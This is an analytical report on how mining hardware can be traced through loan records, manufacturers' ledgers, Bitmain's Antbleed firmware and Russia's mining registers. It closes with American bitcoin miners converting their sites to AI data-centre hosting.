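Iris Energy, the Australian company now called IREN, split the owner, host and user of its machines into separate companies that it controlled. The arrangement is public in unusual detail because NYDIG went to court in Canada. According to the Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision in *NYDIG ABL LLC v. IE CA 3 Holdings Ltd* (2023), Iris said the purpose was to reduce sales tax.

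Two Iris subsidiaries, IE CA 3 and IE CA 4, borrowed from NYDIG or its predecessor and owned the machines. Three other subsidiaries ran the sites in British Columbia and charged the owners a fixed hosting fee per kilowatt-hour. Iris, the parent company, bought the machines' computing power from the owners, also for a fixed fee, and directed it to a mining pool, usually Antpool. The bitcoin went straight to an exchange, where Iris sold it every day.

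Bitmain sold the machines through one account for the whole group, NYDIG lent to the subsidiaries, and the mining pool paid the parent. IE CA 4 was supposed to buy one batch of machines, worth about $62 million, from Bitmain and resell it to IE CA 3. An investigator who asked Bitmain for the buyer could therefore have identified the wrong company within the right group.

In November 2022 the subsidiaries defaulted. Data Center Dynamics reported that they owed more than $107 million and that their machines made about $2 million a month in gross profit, while the loan payments came to $7 million. The $2 million seems to be what the machines could have earned at market rates. According to TheEnergyMag's *PwC Pursues IREN over Bitcoin Miner Debt Dispute in Australia* (2024), the parent paid the subsidiaries about $50 a day per petahash, and their costs were $41.40. The market hashprice had dropped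 to $60 by November. For a fleet of 3.6 EH/s, that gives a gross profit of about $2 million a month at the market price, but only $930,000 at the price the parent paid.

After NYDIG demanded full repayment on 4 November, the hosting subsidiaries ended their contracts, switched off the machines and packed them on pallets. NYDIG complained that this stopped it from mining with them to reduce the debt. Iris answered that its hosts had worried about getting paid, and that NYDIG had a contractual right to run IE CA 4's machines for up to 90 days. NYDIG had instead waited until the 91st day and asked the court for a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a debtor's property. No agreement gave NYDIG the right to run IE CA 3's machines.

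The court appointed the accounting firm PwC on 3 February 2023. PwC had to go back to court to make the parent company answer questions about the subsidiaries' affairs, according to Insolvency Insider's *Receiver's right to Bitcoin?*. The sale process began in June, and the court approved a buyer on 24 August, according to PwC's *IE CA 3 Holdings Limited and IE CA 4 Holdings Limited*. PwC also asked the court to direct Iris to sign a release for the machines. By then the machines had been off for more than nine months. At $2 million a month, the lost profit would have been about $19 million, a sixth of the debt.

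PwC's public summary identifies the buyer only as "the Purchaser". TheEnergyMag later listed Iris among the companies whose machines NYDIG had received, so the lender probably ended up with Iris's machines. They were easy to trace between the default and that sale because they sat on pallets at sites the parties had named in their contracts.

In court, NYDIG claimed the bitcoin the machines had mined as well as the machines themselves. Iris Energy's *Form 6-K* (2023) confirms that the judge rejected the claim to the bitcoin and found that the parent had not guaranteed the loans. But he also declared the sales of computing power to the parent void, because they had moved value out of NYDIG's reach. He put the parent's underpayment for the computing power at between $3 million and $11.9 million.

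Iris appealed and won, as Canadian Lawyer's *IE CA 3 Holdings Ltd. v. NYDIG ABL LLC* reports. Nowina and Rizor (2024) point out in *British Columbia’s Court of Appeal overturns ruling on invalidity of inter-company transfers* that the subsidiaries had disclosed the arrangement before NYDIG lent the money. NYDIG had copies of the hosting and computing contracts on the day they were signed. It knew more about its borrower's machines than most lenders could expect to, but it still couldn't collect the revenue from them.

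### What loan records showed about the machines

Loans produced some of the best public records of who had a claim on mining hardware. In the United States, a lender usually protects its claim by filing a short notice with a state office, naming the borrower and lender and describing the collateral. Other potential lenders can then check whether the hardware is already pledged. If the borrower is a listed company, its reports to regulators often include the terms of the loan. A borrower that goes bankrupt has to list its property and creditors for the court.

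Loan contracts can be more precise than the public notices. IE CA 4's agreement with NYDIG included a schedule listing each machine's location, and IE CA 4 could not move a machine elsewhere without the lender's written consent. The lender had a financial reason to enforce this restriction. A public notice can omit such a schedule and describe the collateral only as "all assets".

Stronghold's other lender, WhiteHawk, replaced a claim on itemised machines with a general claim on the company's assets. In 2021 it lent $40 million against 15,000 machines that a manufacturer called MinerVA was supposed to deliver by the end of the year. MinerVA fell short in both quantity and quality, according to TheEnergyMag's *Stronghold Pledges 5k Bitcoin Miners as Loan Collateral* (2024), so some of the machines covered by the claim did not exist. In October 2022 the two companies replaced the loan with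 a $58 million one secured by substantially everything Stronghold owned, which covered every machine without identifying them individually.

Notices are also harder to find when a company borrows through subsidiaries, because the offices index them by the borrower's legal name. A search for Iris Energy might not lead to IE CA 3 Holdings. Compass's customers would be harder still to find, because someone who paid cash for two machines had no lender and so no loan notice.

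Even a precise record covers only the life of the loan, because the lender needs to know where the machines are only until the debt is settled, in cash or in machines. Stronghold's filing covers its machines through inspection and up to the bill of sale that cancelled the debt. If NYDIG or BankProv then sold them to a miner abroad, the buyer's name would appear in the lender's sales records, but it would appear in a public filing only if the buyer had borrowed to pay for them.

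## Registers of miners and what manufacturers knew about their buyers

Manufacturers and governments could have kept a longer record than lenders did, because every machine starts with its manufacturer and a government can order owners to report. But manufacturers mostly lost track of their machines after the first sale. Russia has gone unusually far among governments. Its tax service now collects serial numbers from mining hosts every quarter, which gives it most of what it would need to track a machine from one owner to the next.

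### Three manufacturers and no list of owners

Almost all bitcoin mining machines come from three companies. Among the firms that Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed in 2024, Bitmain's machines supplied 82.0% of the hashrate, MicroBT's 15.0% and Canaan's 2.1%. The three companies' combined sales records would therefore list the first buyer of nearly every machine. But according to Cambridge, Bitcoin has no central registry of participants, so the exact mix of hardware is largely unknown.

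Nobody needs permission to mine, so a buyer can plug in a second-hand machine without telling the network or the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to know who paid and where to deliver, but it earns nothing from a resale and may lose the sale of a new machine. Its sales records can also be misleading about who owns a machine, even at the first sale. For example, Bitmain sold to Iris Energy's whole group through one account, although particular subsidiaries owned the machines.

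Resales would quickly make such a ledger out of date. The surveyed firms expected to retire 11.1% of their hashrate in the second half of 2024. Scaled up to the whole network, that is 61.8 EH/s, or about 650,000 machines as fast as the Antminer S19 the researchers used as a benchmark. The firms expected to recycle, sell or reuse 86.9% of this hardware. The survey doesn't give a separate figure for sales, but about three quarters of the 31 firms that answered another question said they repurposed, sold or donated old machines. If only a third of the retired machines changed hands, the ledgers would have gained more than 200,000 wrong entries in six months.

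### What Nvidia knew about miners

Nvidia had a harder time than Bitmain identifying miners, because buyers could use the same graphics card for games or for mining. *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, made public some of what Nvidia knew about its buyers.

The price of ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. Some of Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the extra demand for gaming cards. Managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply for gamers, so that year the company launched a line of processors for large mining operations. The line was called CMP, as were the mining-only cards of 2021.

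Nvidia knew its CMP sales, but it couldn't track when miners bought gaming cards or which ones. Its staff estimated, "using various assumptions", that mining was a significant reason for the growth in gaming revenue, which was up 52% year over year in one quarter and 25% in the next.

In its reports for those two quarters, Nvidia told investors that mining had boosted the part of the business that included CMP sales, but did not mention mining as a reason for the growth in gaming. The SEC found that this gave investors the false impression that miners had little to do with the gaming figures. Analysts had been asking managers about mining's effect on gaming sales because they wanted to know whether the growth would last. Nvidia disclosed that effect in its annual report in February 2018.

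In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million, about 0.06% of its revenue for the year in question, without admitting or denying the findings. The order bars Nvidia from using the penalty to reduce any damages it might owe investors who sue over the same facts. Kristina Littman, the head of the SEC's crypto unit, said Nvidia had "deprived investors of critical information" (SEC, 2022).

The disclosure rules cover whatever affects a company's results, so Nvidia needed only a reasonable estimate of miners' share of sales. It had no duty to identify particular buyers, and the SEC did not fault it for failing to trace its cards. The SEC's order doesn't include Nvidia's estimates or the assumptions behind them, so nobody outside the company can compare them with later counts based on Ethereum's hashrate. Sales staff who talked to buyers in China probably had better information than anyone who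 worked from the blockchain, but even a very good estimate of total sales to miners would not help an investigator locate individual cards.

### Antbleed

In April 2017, an anonymous researcher disclosed a function in the firmware of Bitmain's Antminers that contained the beginnings of a system that could have tracked each machine. Critics named it Antbleed. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else’s)* explains how it worked.

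1. When a machine came online, and every one to eleven minutes after that, it tried to contact a server at an internet address that Bitmain owned.
2. If a server answered, the machine would send its serial number, its IP address and its MAC address, an identifier for its network hardware.
3. The server would reply "true" or "false".
4. On "true" the machine would carry on. On "false" it would print "Stop mining!!!" and stop.

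At the time of disclosure no server was running at that address, so the function did nothing. But the researcher had confirmed on an Antminer that a "false" reply stopped the machine. Other developers, including Marek Palatinus, the chief executive of the hardware company Satoshi Labs, checked it independently, according to CoinDesk's *Antbleed*.

The researcher pointed out that Bitmain could match the serial numbers with its sales and delivery records. With the server running, the company would have had each machine's serial number and approximate location, with the date, updated every few minutes. This resembles the location checks that American legislators have considered for AI chips. Bitmain would still not have known who currently held a machine, because its sales records would list only the first buyer. But if a machine registered to a customer in one country started reporting from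 another, Bitmain would have known that somebody had moved or sold it.

#### Theft by hosts

Bitmain said it had planned the function so that owners whose machines ran on other people's premises could shut them down if they were stolen, and so that the police would have more information for tracking them. It cited three cases: a host in Shenyang withheld about 1,000 Antminers from their owner in 2014, a host in Georgia withheld about 2,000 in 2015, and somebody withheld a batch of Bitmain's own machines in Canada in 2017 and sold them without its consent. Bitmain's chief executive, Jihan Wu, gave the same explanation in crypto.news' *Feature, Bug or Backdoor?*.

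The first two cases fit this account, but the third, the Canadian theft, happened too late to have been a reason for writing the code. Bitmain said it had started work on the function with the Antminer S7, which reached customers in 2015, and had shut down its test server in December 2016. The code had been in the public firmware since July 2016. The theft still shows that the risk was real, since even the largest manufacturer lost control of machines it owned.

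#### The objections

Critics were more worried about who else could use the function. The machines didn't check who was answering, so an internet provider, hacker or government that could impersonate Bitmain's server could have stopped them. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, estimated in a post reproduced by CriptoNoticias that about 70% of the network's hashrate was vulnerable. The researcher's own figure was at least half. Todd also thought Bitmain might have wanted a last resort for shutting down competitors. At the time, the industry was in a bitter dispute over how Bitcoin should expand.

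Bitmain first replied that the function gave it no control over machines it didn't own. But the code made every affected machine obey whatever server answered at Bitmain's address, whoever owned the machine. Bitmain later said that the function had never worked fully and that leaving the unfinished code in the firmware was a bug, and it apologised.

#### Removal and its limits

Bitmain released new firmware without the function for five models, the S9, R4, T9, L3 and L3+. It also told farm owners they could instead add one line to the machine's settings, which made the machine look for the server on itself and never contact Bitmain. A dishonest host with access to the machine could add the same line, so the function would have caught only thieves who hadn't heard of it.

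Bitmain promised to keep developing the function, but owners would have to switch it on and would run the server themselves. That would have met the main objection, but Bitmain would have received no data. Owners like the Compass Mining customers whose machines stayed in Siberia in 2022 might have been able to shut them down from abroad. After a sale, however, the buyer would have had to connect the machine to their own server or leave the function off, so each owner would have had only their own part of the machine's history.

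Any tracking through firmware also depends on owners keeping the manufacturer's software, and many don't. In the Cambridge survey, machines running manufacturers' firmware supplied only 44.4% of the hashrate of the 31 firms that answered. Vnish, an independent product, accounted for 26.4%, and the firms' own firmware for 17.6%. Miners switch for more control and often more hashrate from the same electricity, but switching would also remove any tracking the manufacturer had built in.

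### Russia's register of miners

Governments have mostly wanted to know about miners because of tax and electricity. Kazakhstan cracked down on unregistered miners during a power shortage, and similar concerns led to the rules in Russia, now the largest mining country after the United States.

Mining has been legal in Russia since 1 November 2024, but companies and sole traders must join a register run by the Federal Tax Service. Hosts have a separate register. Private individuals don't have to register if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Клерк's *Налоговая*. That is enough to run two Antminer S21 Pros around the clock. Miners must report the coins they mine each month by the 20th of the following month, according to Клерк's *Налоговая упростила подачу отчетности для майнеров*. Companies, sole traders and individuals each file through their own online account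 with the tax service.

The register of miners grew steadily until 2026, when it shrank for the first time. The figures below are from the consultancy Quattor Advisory, which analysed the tax service's open data for CNews' *Майнинг охладился* (2026).

| | Joined, January–September 2026 | Left, January–September 2026 | Registered on 1 October 2026 | Left since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
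| Companies | 161 | 121 | 654 | 190 |
| Sole traders | 204 | 254 | 819 | 416 |
| Total | 365 | 375 | 1,473 | 606 |

If nobody signed up twice, about 2,080 miners have been on the register at some point, and 29% of them have left. About 65% of those who left in 2026 did so by choice. Most of the others were sole traders who had closed their businesses. The tax service has never removed a miner for breaking the money-laundering rules.

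Gaik Martirosyan, the managing partner of Quattor Advisory, said that some of these entrepreneurs were selling their equipment because mining had paid less than they hoped. The consultancy also mentioned the energy ministry's proposals to raise miners' electricity tariffs to between two and five times their current level. Sole traders can close a business in a few days, but a company takes about four months to wind up, so some of the companies on the list may already have stopped mining.

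A miner who leaves the register can sell the hardware to anyone, and the buyer appears on the register only if they run a business and sign up. A sole trader who sells all but two machines can also leave and continue mining legally as a private individual.

### How many miners complied

Estimates of how many Russians should have registered vary enormously, partly because the sources count different groups.

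| Figure | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,473 | Companies and sole traders on the miners' register, October 2026 | CNews |
| over 5,500 | All miners who regularly report coins to the tax service, February 2026 | MEXC |
| about 50,000 | People and companies who may be mining legally, spring 2026 | CNews |
| over 190,000 | Illegal miners, according to a parliamentary committee head | Acsour |
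| 300,000 | All presumed miners | sia.ru |

According to MEXC's *Over 5,500 crypto miners come out of the shadow economy* (2026), the 5,500 includes miners who don't have to register. The consultancy Acsour attributes the estimate of 190,000 illegal miners to Aksakov, a committee head in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. The total of 300,000 comes from sia.ru's *Конец «серой» зоны* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the newspaper Vedomosti.

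The lowest estimate of the share of miners who have registered is 0.5%, or 1,473 out of 300,000. That isn't a fair measure of compliance, because many of the 300,000 may have only a machine or two at home and not need to register. Comparing the 5,500 who report coins with the 190,000 who Aksakov says are mining illegally gives a rate of about 3%.

The figure of 50,000 comes from a government bill's explanatory note, which CNews' *В России готовится уголовная статья за незаконный майнинг* (2026) quotes. The note also gives a figure of 1,489 registered hosts, close to the 1,483 miners on the miners' register at the start of the year, so somebody may have mixed up the two lists. If so, the 50,000 may be mislabelled too.

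The register probably covers more of Russia's mining than the number of registered miners suggests. Luxor estimated Russia's share of the network at 17.2% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 160 EH/s, which is equivalent to 1.6 million machines at 100 TH/s each. If the registered miners owned all of them, they would average about 1,100 machines each, enough for a medium-sized farm of three or four megawatts. That is plausible for many of the companies, though less so for the sole traders. The register could therefore cover a large share of Russia's machines even if it covers very few of its miners, but only a count of machines would show whether it does.

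Electricity data suggest that a lot of mining happens outside the register. The telecoms company MTS, using electricity meter readings, reported that the number of mining farms grew 44% in 2025. *Число майнинговых ферм в России выросло на 8%* (Сергеева, 2026) reports a further 8% rise between late July and September 2026. The register shrank slightly over the first nine months of 2026. Some of the new farms may belong to registered miners with several sites, or to individuals below the limit, so the growth was not necessarily all illegal.

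### Penalties that came late

Russia required miners to register before it had specific penalties for those who didn't. A bill with fines reached parliament in January 2026, and CNews' *За незаконный майнинг в России будут штрафовать на сумму до 10 миллионов* (2026) lists the amounts.

- Mining in a region where the government has banned it would cost a private individual 100,000 to 150,000 roubles and the equipment. Companies would pay 1 to 2 million, or 5 to 10 million for a repeat offence.
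- Mining without the right to do so would cost 100,000 to 500,000 roubles.
- Failing to report coins would cost from 100,000 roubles for individuals to 500,000 for companies.
- A hosting company that served a miner who was not on the register would pay 400,000 to 500,000 roubles.

A second bill, from March 2026, would make unregistered mining or hosting a crime if it caused damage above 3.5 million roubles or brought in income above a threshold. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison for amounts from 13.5 million roubles or for an organised group. Offenders who repaid the damage could escape punishment.

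On 3 May 2026, Ведомости's *Минэнерго намерено ускорить введение уголовного наказания за незаконный майнинг* (2026) still described both as proposals, and a deputy energy minister said he hoped for a big step forward that year. According to the sia.ru article, the penalties already apply, which contradicts the newspaper it summarises. By early May, then, miners had been subject to a registration rule for eighteen months without these fines.

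The proposed fines are small compared with the tax a miner could avoid over several years. Miners paid about 567 million roubles in tax for 2025, according to sia.ru, or roughly 100,000 for each of the 5,500 who report. The minimum fine for mining without the right to do so is also about 100,000 roubles, and only miners who get caught would pay it. A few large companies pay most of the tax, so the average overstates what a small miner would owe, but a small miner who expected to stay hidden for several years would still have little financial reason to come forward. Confiscation would be a stronger threat, though the fines bill applies it to regions with a ban.

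Until now, the authorities have mainly caught illegal miners through their electricity use and the damage they cause. In October 2025, police in the Leningrad region shut a mining farm that investigators said had used more than 1 billion roubles of stolen power. *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (CNews, July 2026) reported that a Krasnoyarsk politician's company had disguised a mine in a forest as a bee farm. The authorities froze the property of the politician and his business partner, and the case involves a claim for damages.

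Regional bans make it riskier for miners to report honestly. The Russian government has banned mining in ten regions from January 2025 until 2031, and a ban for Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of the Kursk region took effect on 15 August 2026, according to РИА Новости's *В Москве и Подмосковье вступает в силу запрет майнинга криптовалют* (2026). Registered miners in these places were easy to find, while unregistered ones might escape notice unless their power use gave them away. According to sia.ru, restrictions in Siberia have already cut the load on the grid by 320 megawatts, the draw of around 100,000 machines at just over 3 kilowatts each. That figure doesn't show whether the owners moved the machines, sold them or switched them off.

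### Serial numbers in the hosts' reports

Russia also collects data on individual machines by requiring registered hosts to send the tax service (ФНС России) a file about their customers every quarter. The official specification, *Формат представления в налоговый орган сведений, указанных в пункте 1 статьи 86.5* (2025), lists fields ranging from the building down to the individual machine.

- For each site, the host gives the address and its code in the state address register.
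- For each customer at that site, it gives the name and the tax number or identity document.
- For each machine, it gives the model, the serial number and the number of hours it ran in the quarter.
- For each group of machines, it gives the electricity tariff, the power used, the coins mined, the mining pool and a link to a web page that monitors the machines live.

ФНС России's *Методика формирования файла со сведениями по ст. 86.5 НК РФ* requires a serial number and a separate entry for each machine. If a machine moves from one monitoring group to another during the quarter, the host should list it in both and divide the hours between them. The total can't exceed 2,208, the number of hours in a 92-day quarter.

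These files have no field for a machine's previous holder, but the tax service could identify that holder by serial number. If a machine appeared in the first quarter under one customer in Irkutsk and in the second under another in Krasnodar, sorting the reports by serial number would show both customers, both hosts and the quarter in which the machine changed hands. The serial number would still link the two entries if the machine spent the second quarter in a warehouse and reappeared in the third.

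A table of the five custody fields shows how this compares with the other records of mining hardware.

| Record | Serial number | Holder | Place | Date | Previous holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sales ledger | Probably | First buyer | Delivery address | Date of sale | None to record |
| Antbleed, if Bitmain had run the server | Yes | No | Approximate | Every few minutes | No |
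| Cambridge mining map | No | No | Country | Month | No |
| Russian hosts' reports | Yes | Host and customer | Street address | Quarter | By comparing reports |

Of the records described here, only the hosts' reports could track a machine through a resale. They also list the host and the customer together, so in a dispute like the one over the Compass machines, a court could see which customer a host had declared. If the host had listed only the broker, the reports would not show the court who the real owners were.

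Machines can drop out of the reports in several ways, however. The field for hours accepts nothing below one, so a machine that didn't run has no valid entry, and machines are idle while owners ship, store and sell them. If a machine leaves the country, it disappears from the reports with no record of where it went. The tax service's file-testing software checks a file's structure, and the serial number can be any text of up to 255 characters, so a typing mistake could break the link between a machine's entries in two quarters. Hosts can also state that they don't know a customer's monitoring link, which removes the easiest way to check that the machines exist.

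The tax service uses the register to check miners' costs and income. In an audit, it multiplies the highest tariff in a miner's entry by the electricity used to calculate the most the miner could have spent on power. This calculation doesn't use any information about where a machine was before.

The energy ministry worked with the tax service and the digital ministry to compile a separate list of mining equipment. The government has sent it to regions with a lot of mining so that they can identify who uses electricity for mining and apply special tariffs, according to Acsour.

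Hosts are still better placed than the tax service to make miners comply. They know which machines are in their buildings and can refuse unregistered customers, and the proposed fine for serving such customers would give them a reason to ask about registration. Miners who need a large power connection can't easily avoid using a host.

Small buyers can avoid the registers, though. If a farm sold 1,000 machines in pairs to 500 people who ran them at home, the machines would disappear from the hosts' reports and none of the buyers would have to register. Miners' own monthly reports also have a section on equipment, according to ФНС России's *Методика формирования файла отчета майнера*, so the tax service could in theory trace the machines there. But in February 2026 only about 5,500 miners in Russia were regularly reporting their coins.

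## Bitcoin mining sites converted to AI hosting

Many of the largest American bitcoin miners and hosting companies are removing mining machines from their buildings to make room for AI. Falling coin prices and soaring energy costs have sped up these conversions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026). Some companies rent out their sites and power, while others buy AI chips and sell computing time.

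By July 2026, listed mining companies had announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, according to CoinShares' *The convergence of Bitcoin mining and AI*. That total is probably too low, because CoinShares had already published it in March, before some of the year's large deals. CoinShares is the source of many of the most quoted figures on these conversions, and it has an interest in making them look profitable because it sells a fund that holds shares in the companies.

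### What a converted site keeps

CoinShares argues that the AI industry is short of "energised land", meaning sites that already have a grid connection, high-voltage equipment, cooling and contracts to buy power. Such sites take years to permit and build, and miners spent a decade assembling them.

AI data centres need much more expensive infrastructure than bitcoin mines, which suggests that a converted site keeps little of the mine's original infrastructure. Butterfill (2026), in *CoinShares 2026 Report*, a translation of the firm's quarterly mining report, estimates that infrastructure costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt for a bitcoin mine and $8 million to $15 million for an AI data centre. An earlier CoinShares estimate, which MEXC repeated, put the AI figure as high as $20 million per megawatt.

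On those figures, a 100-megawatt site costs $70 million to $100 million to build as a mine and $800 million to $1.5 billion to build for AI. Even reusing the entire mine would save an AI builder only 5% to 12% of the cost. The mine owner's main advantage is time, because a rival without a grid connection may have to wait years for one.

Butterfill adds that most of the announced contracts are for new data centres. A "conversion" therefore often means a new building that uses the same land or power connection, while the owner shuts the old mining halls to free electricity.

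CoinShares counts cooling among the things miners can offer, but this is disputed. Its argument works better for miners' expertise in moving heat out of a building than for their equipment. IREN's expansion at Childress, Texas, for example, is for liquid-cooled GPUs, which need pipework that a hall of fan-cooled ASICs doesn't have.

Most mines also lack backup power. A bitcoin miner can switch off at any time and lose only the income from those hours, and some miners get cheaper electricity by agreeing to switch off when the grid is short of power. Butterfill notes that AI work needs nearly continuous power, so an AI site needs a way to keep running during a power cut.

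Core Scientific's accounts show that converting a mine to AI hosting can mean demolishing much of it. The company restated its results because it had wrongly recorded as assets parts of its sites that it had committed to remove. TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026) lists Core Scientific, which recorded an impairment of $266.5 million, among several miners that disclosed write-downs or large-scale dismantling tied to AI conversions.

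### What a megawatt earns

CoinShares estimated in September 2026 that AI-focused miners made a profit of about $1.5 million a year per megawatt from AI, against $500,000 from mining, according to The Block's *Bitcoin price recovery unlikely to lure AI-focused miners back, CoinShares says* (2026). This gap is less decisive than it looks.

A one-megawatt load running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so CoinShares' AI profit figure comes to $171 per megawatt-hour. But TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) puts the median revenue from renting out powered space at about $175 per megawatt-hour. No landlord could keep $171 of that after paying for the building, even if the tenant paid for the electricity. CoinShares' figure must therefore exclude construction costs or be based on companies that sell cloud computing at much higher prices.

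A building cost of $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, spread over a 12-year lease, is about $670,000 to $1.25 million a year before interest. Subtracting that from the $1.5 million would leave $250,000 to $830,000. Mining's $500,000 is near the middle of that range, but miners probably also have to buy their ASICs with that money.

Steadier income explains the rush to AI hosting better than higher income does. By TheEnergyMag's estimate, the newest water-cooled Antminer, the S23 Hyd, earned $179 per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the median AI hosting landlord. But a lease can guarantee payments for a decade, and the tenant may cover the electricity. Hashprice, the daily revenue per unit of mining power, fell to a record low monthly average of $27.70 per petahash in June 2026. In that quarter, the average listed miner spent about $75,500 in cash to produce a bitcoin, and bitcoin was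 at $58,400 when the quarter ended.

### The main conversions

The table gives the size of the best-documented contracts and the latest stage each had reached.

| Host | AI customer | Contract | Planned power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 12 years, $10.2 billion | 590 MW by early 2027 | Billing for 485 MW at the end of September 2026 |
| IREN | Microsoft | 5 years, $9.7 billion | Up to 200 MW at Childress | About $200 million of AI cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, from all customers |
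| TeraWulf | Several | Over $12 billion in total | – | 39 MW running at its Lake Mariner site by March 2026 |
| Cipher | Fluidstack | Several billion dollars | 300 MW at Barber Lake | No revenue by March 2026 |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack | 15 years, $7 billion | 245 MW at River Bend, Louisiana | First hall due in early 2027 |

#### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

Core Scientific's tenant is CoreWeave, a cloud company that began as an Ethereum miner. The arrangement is colocation, meaning that Core Scientific hosts the computers but does not own them.

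Core Scientific moved from mining to AI hosting in steps. Butterfill reported in March 2026 that about 350 megawatts had power but that the company was billing for only about 200. It was billing for 395 by the end of June and 485 by the end of September, according to figures in CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027*. Engineers were still testing roughly the last 100 megawatts. The company's colocation revenue rose from $15 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $215 million a year later.

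CoreWeave also tried to buy its landlord, but shareholders rejected the merger on 30 October 2025. Under the merger, CoreWeave would have owned the buildings it rents, but the chips would have stayed in the same racks with the same holder.

By the end of September 2026, Core Scientific had nearly 50% fewer mining machines online than at the end of 2025, and it planned to stop mining in December. Its remaining machines were losing money. According to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*, management said the company ran them only to use up electricity it had already contracted to buy.

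#### IREN and Microsoft

IREN, formerly Iris Energy, sells computing time on Nvidia chips instead of renting out space for them. In November 2025, it disclosed a contract with Microsoft that covers a recent Nvidia model, the GB300.

IREN's AI cloud business brought in $17.3 million in the last quarter of 2025 and about $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 182% from the previous quarter, according to The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026). If Microsoft pays evenly over five years, its contract alone would be worth $485 million a quarter, and IREN also has contracts with Nvidia and 13 other customers. So in the third quarter of 2026, eight to eleven months after the disclosure, IREN was on average supplying less than half of what it had promised Microsoft.

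IREN's average operating hashrate fell from 45.3 EH/s in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.8 EH/s a year later. The company aimed to substantially complete its move from mining to AI hosting by 31 December 2026 and expected to do a little mining through 2027. During the move, some of its data centres hold both mining ASICs and AI chips.

#### TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8

Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, has become a tenant of several former miners, including TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8. Google backs Fluidstack's agreement with Cipher, which reassures lenders that Cipher will receive its rent.

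By the first quarter of 2026, TeraWulf was earning more from AI tenants than from bitcoin and was winding down its last 145 megawatts of mining. By July it had signed a lease with the AI developer Anthropic, a deal that the investment firm VanEck (2026) counted among the best-paying in the sector. Cipher is moving more slowly, and CoinShares expects it to leave mining by the end of 2027. Hut 8 has a second 15-year lease, reported at $9.8 billion, for its Beacon Point campus in Texas.

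#### Keel, Riot and CleanSpark

Keel Infrastructure, formerly Bitfarms, dismantled mines before it had AI revenue to replace their income. CoinShares calls it the first listed miner to stop mining entirely, in June 2026. However, Crowdfund Insider's *Publicly Listed Bitcoin Mining Firms Shift Resources Toward AI and Computing Apps* reports that Keel had closed only its American mines and was still mining in Canada during the transition. CoinShares expected Keel to report no mining revenue for the third quarter, which would confirm that it had stopped entirely. Either way, Keel removed its American machines before construction of the data centres began. Such a site has neither mining machines nor AI servers for a while, though it would still appear on a list of AI projects.

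Riot leased space to the chipmaker AMD and later signed a deal with Anthropic, which sent Riot's shares up 20% in August 2026, according to a headline in TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026). CleanSpark had announced no specific AI plans when Butterfill wrote in March, but by August it had a lease worth $6.6 billion.

Some of these decisions would be hard to undo. CoinShares cites leases of 15 years or more and expects miners that have committed their sites to AI not to return to mining even if bitcoin recovers. Riot, MARA, HIVE and Bitdeer have kept more freedom to go back. Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI* argues that the two businesses can share a site, with bitcoin machines using the power when AI demand is low. If many sites work that way, the presence of ASICs will not rule out AI chips at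 the same site.

### How much of miners' revenue comes from AI

CoinShares estimated that AI supplied about a third of miners' revenue in November 2026 and could supply half by the end of the year (Daodu, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*). In March, CoinShares had estimated the share at about 30% and thought it could reach 70% by December.

These figures suggest that almost nothing changed in eight months, which can't be right. The March figure was probably too high, or covered a narrower group of companies. Of the four companies whose shares Butterfill lists for the last quarter of 2025, only Core Scientific was above 30%, and CleanSpark earned nothing from AI. In a February research note for S&P Global, Ansari (2026) called the sector's revenue from AI and high-performance computing modest. The companies that converted early have since changed a great deal.

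| Company | Share from AI, last quarter of 2025 | Latest share from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | 39% | 92% (third quarter of 2026) |
| IREN | 9% | 88% (third quarter of 2026) |
| TeraWulf | 27% | More than from mining (first quarter of 2026) |
| HIVE | 5% | About 10% (chief executive, August 2026) |

AI's average share of miners' revenue stays low because companies such as MARA and Bitdeer still mine on a very large scale. Revenue share is also a poor guide to how many AI chips have arrived. It rises when the bitcoin price falls, even if nobody installs new chips. A company that rents out space also reports much less revenue than a cloud operator with the same number of chips, because rent excludes most of the chips' value.

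### Where the bitcoin machines went

The conversions displaced a lot of hardware. TheEnergyMag estimated that the listed miners it follows lost 56 EH/s in the first half of 2026, or 15% of their total, while the whole network's hashrate fell by 10%. The 23% in its headline must refer to a different group or period. IREN is the clearest case. Its hashrate fell by 36.5 EH/s over the year to September. Its machines used about 15 joules per terahash, so the lost capacity had drawn close to 550 megawatts. If the machines removed were all Antminer S21 Pros, there were about 157,000 of them.

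#### What owners said they would do

The best evidence of what owners do with old mining machines is a Cambridge Judge Business School survey from mid-2024, before most of these conversions. The firms surveyed expected to resell, repurpose or recycle 86.9% of the machines they were about to retire and throw away the other 13.1%. Across the whole network, that 13.1% would be about 85,000 machines in six months, if all were as fast as an Antminer S19.

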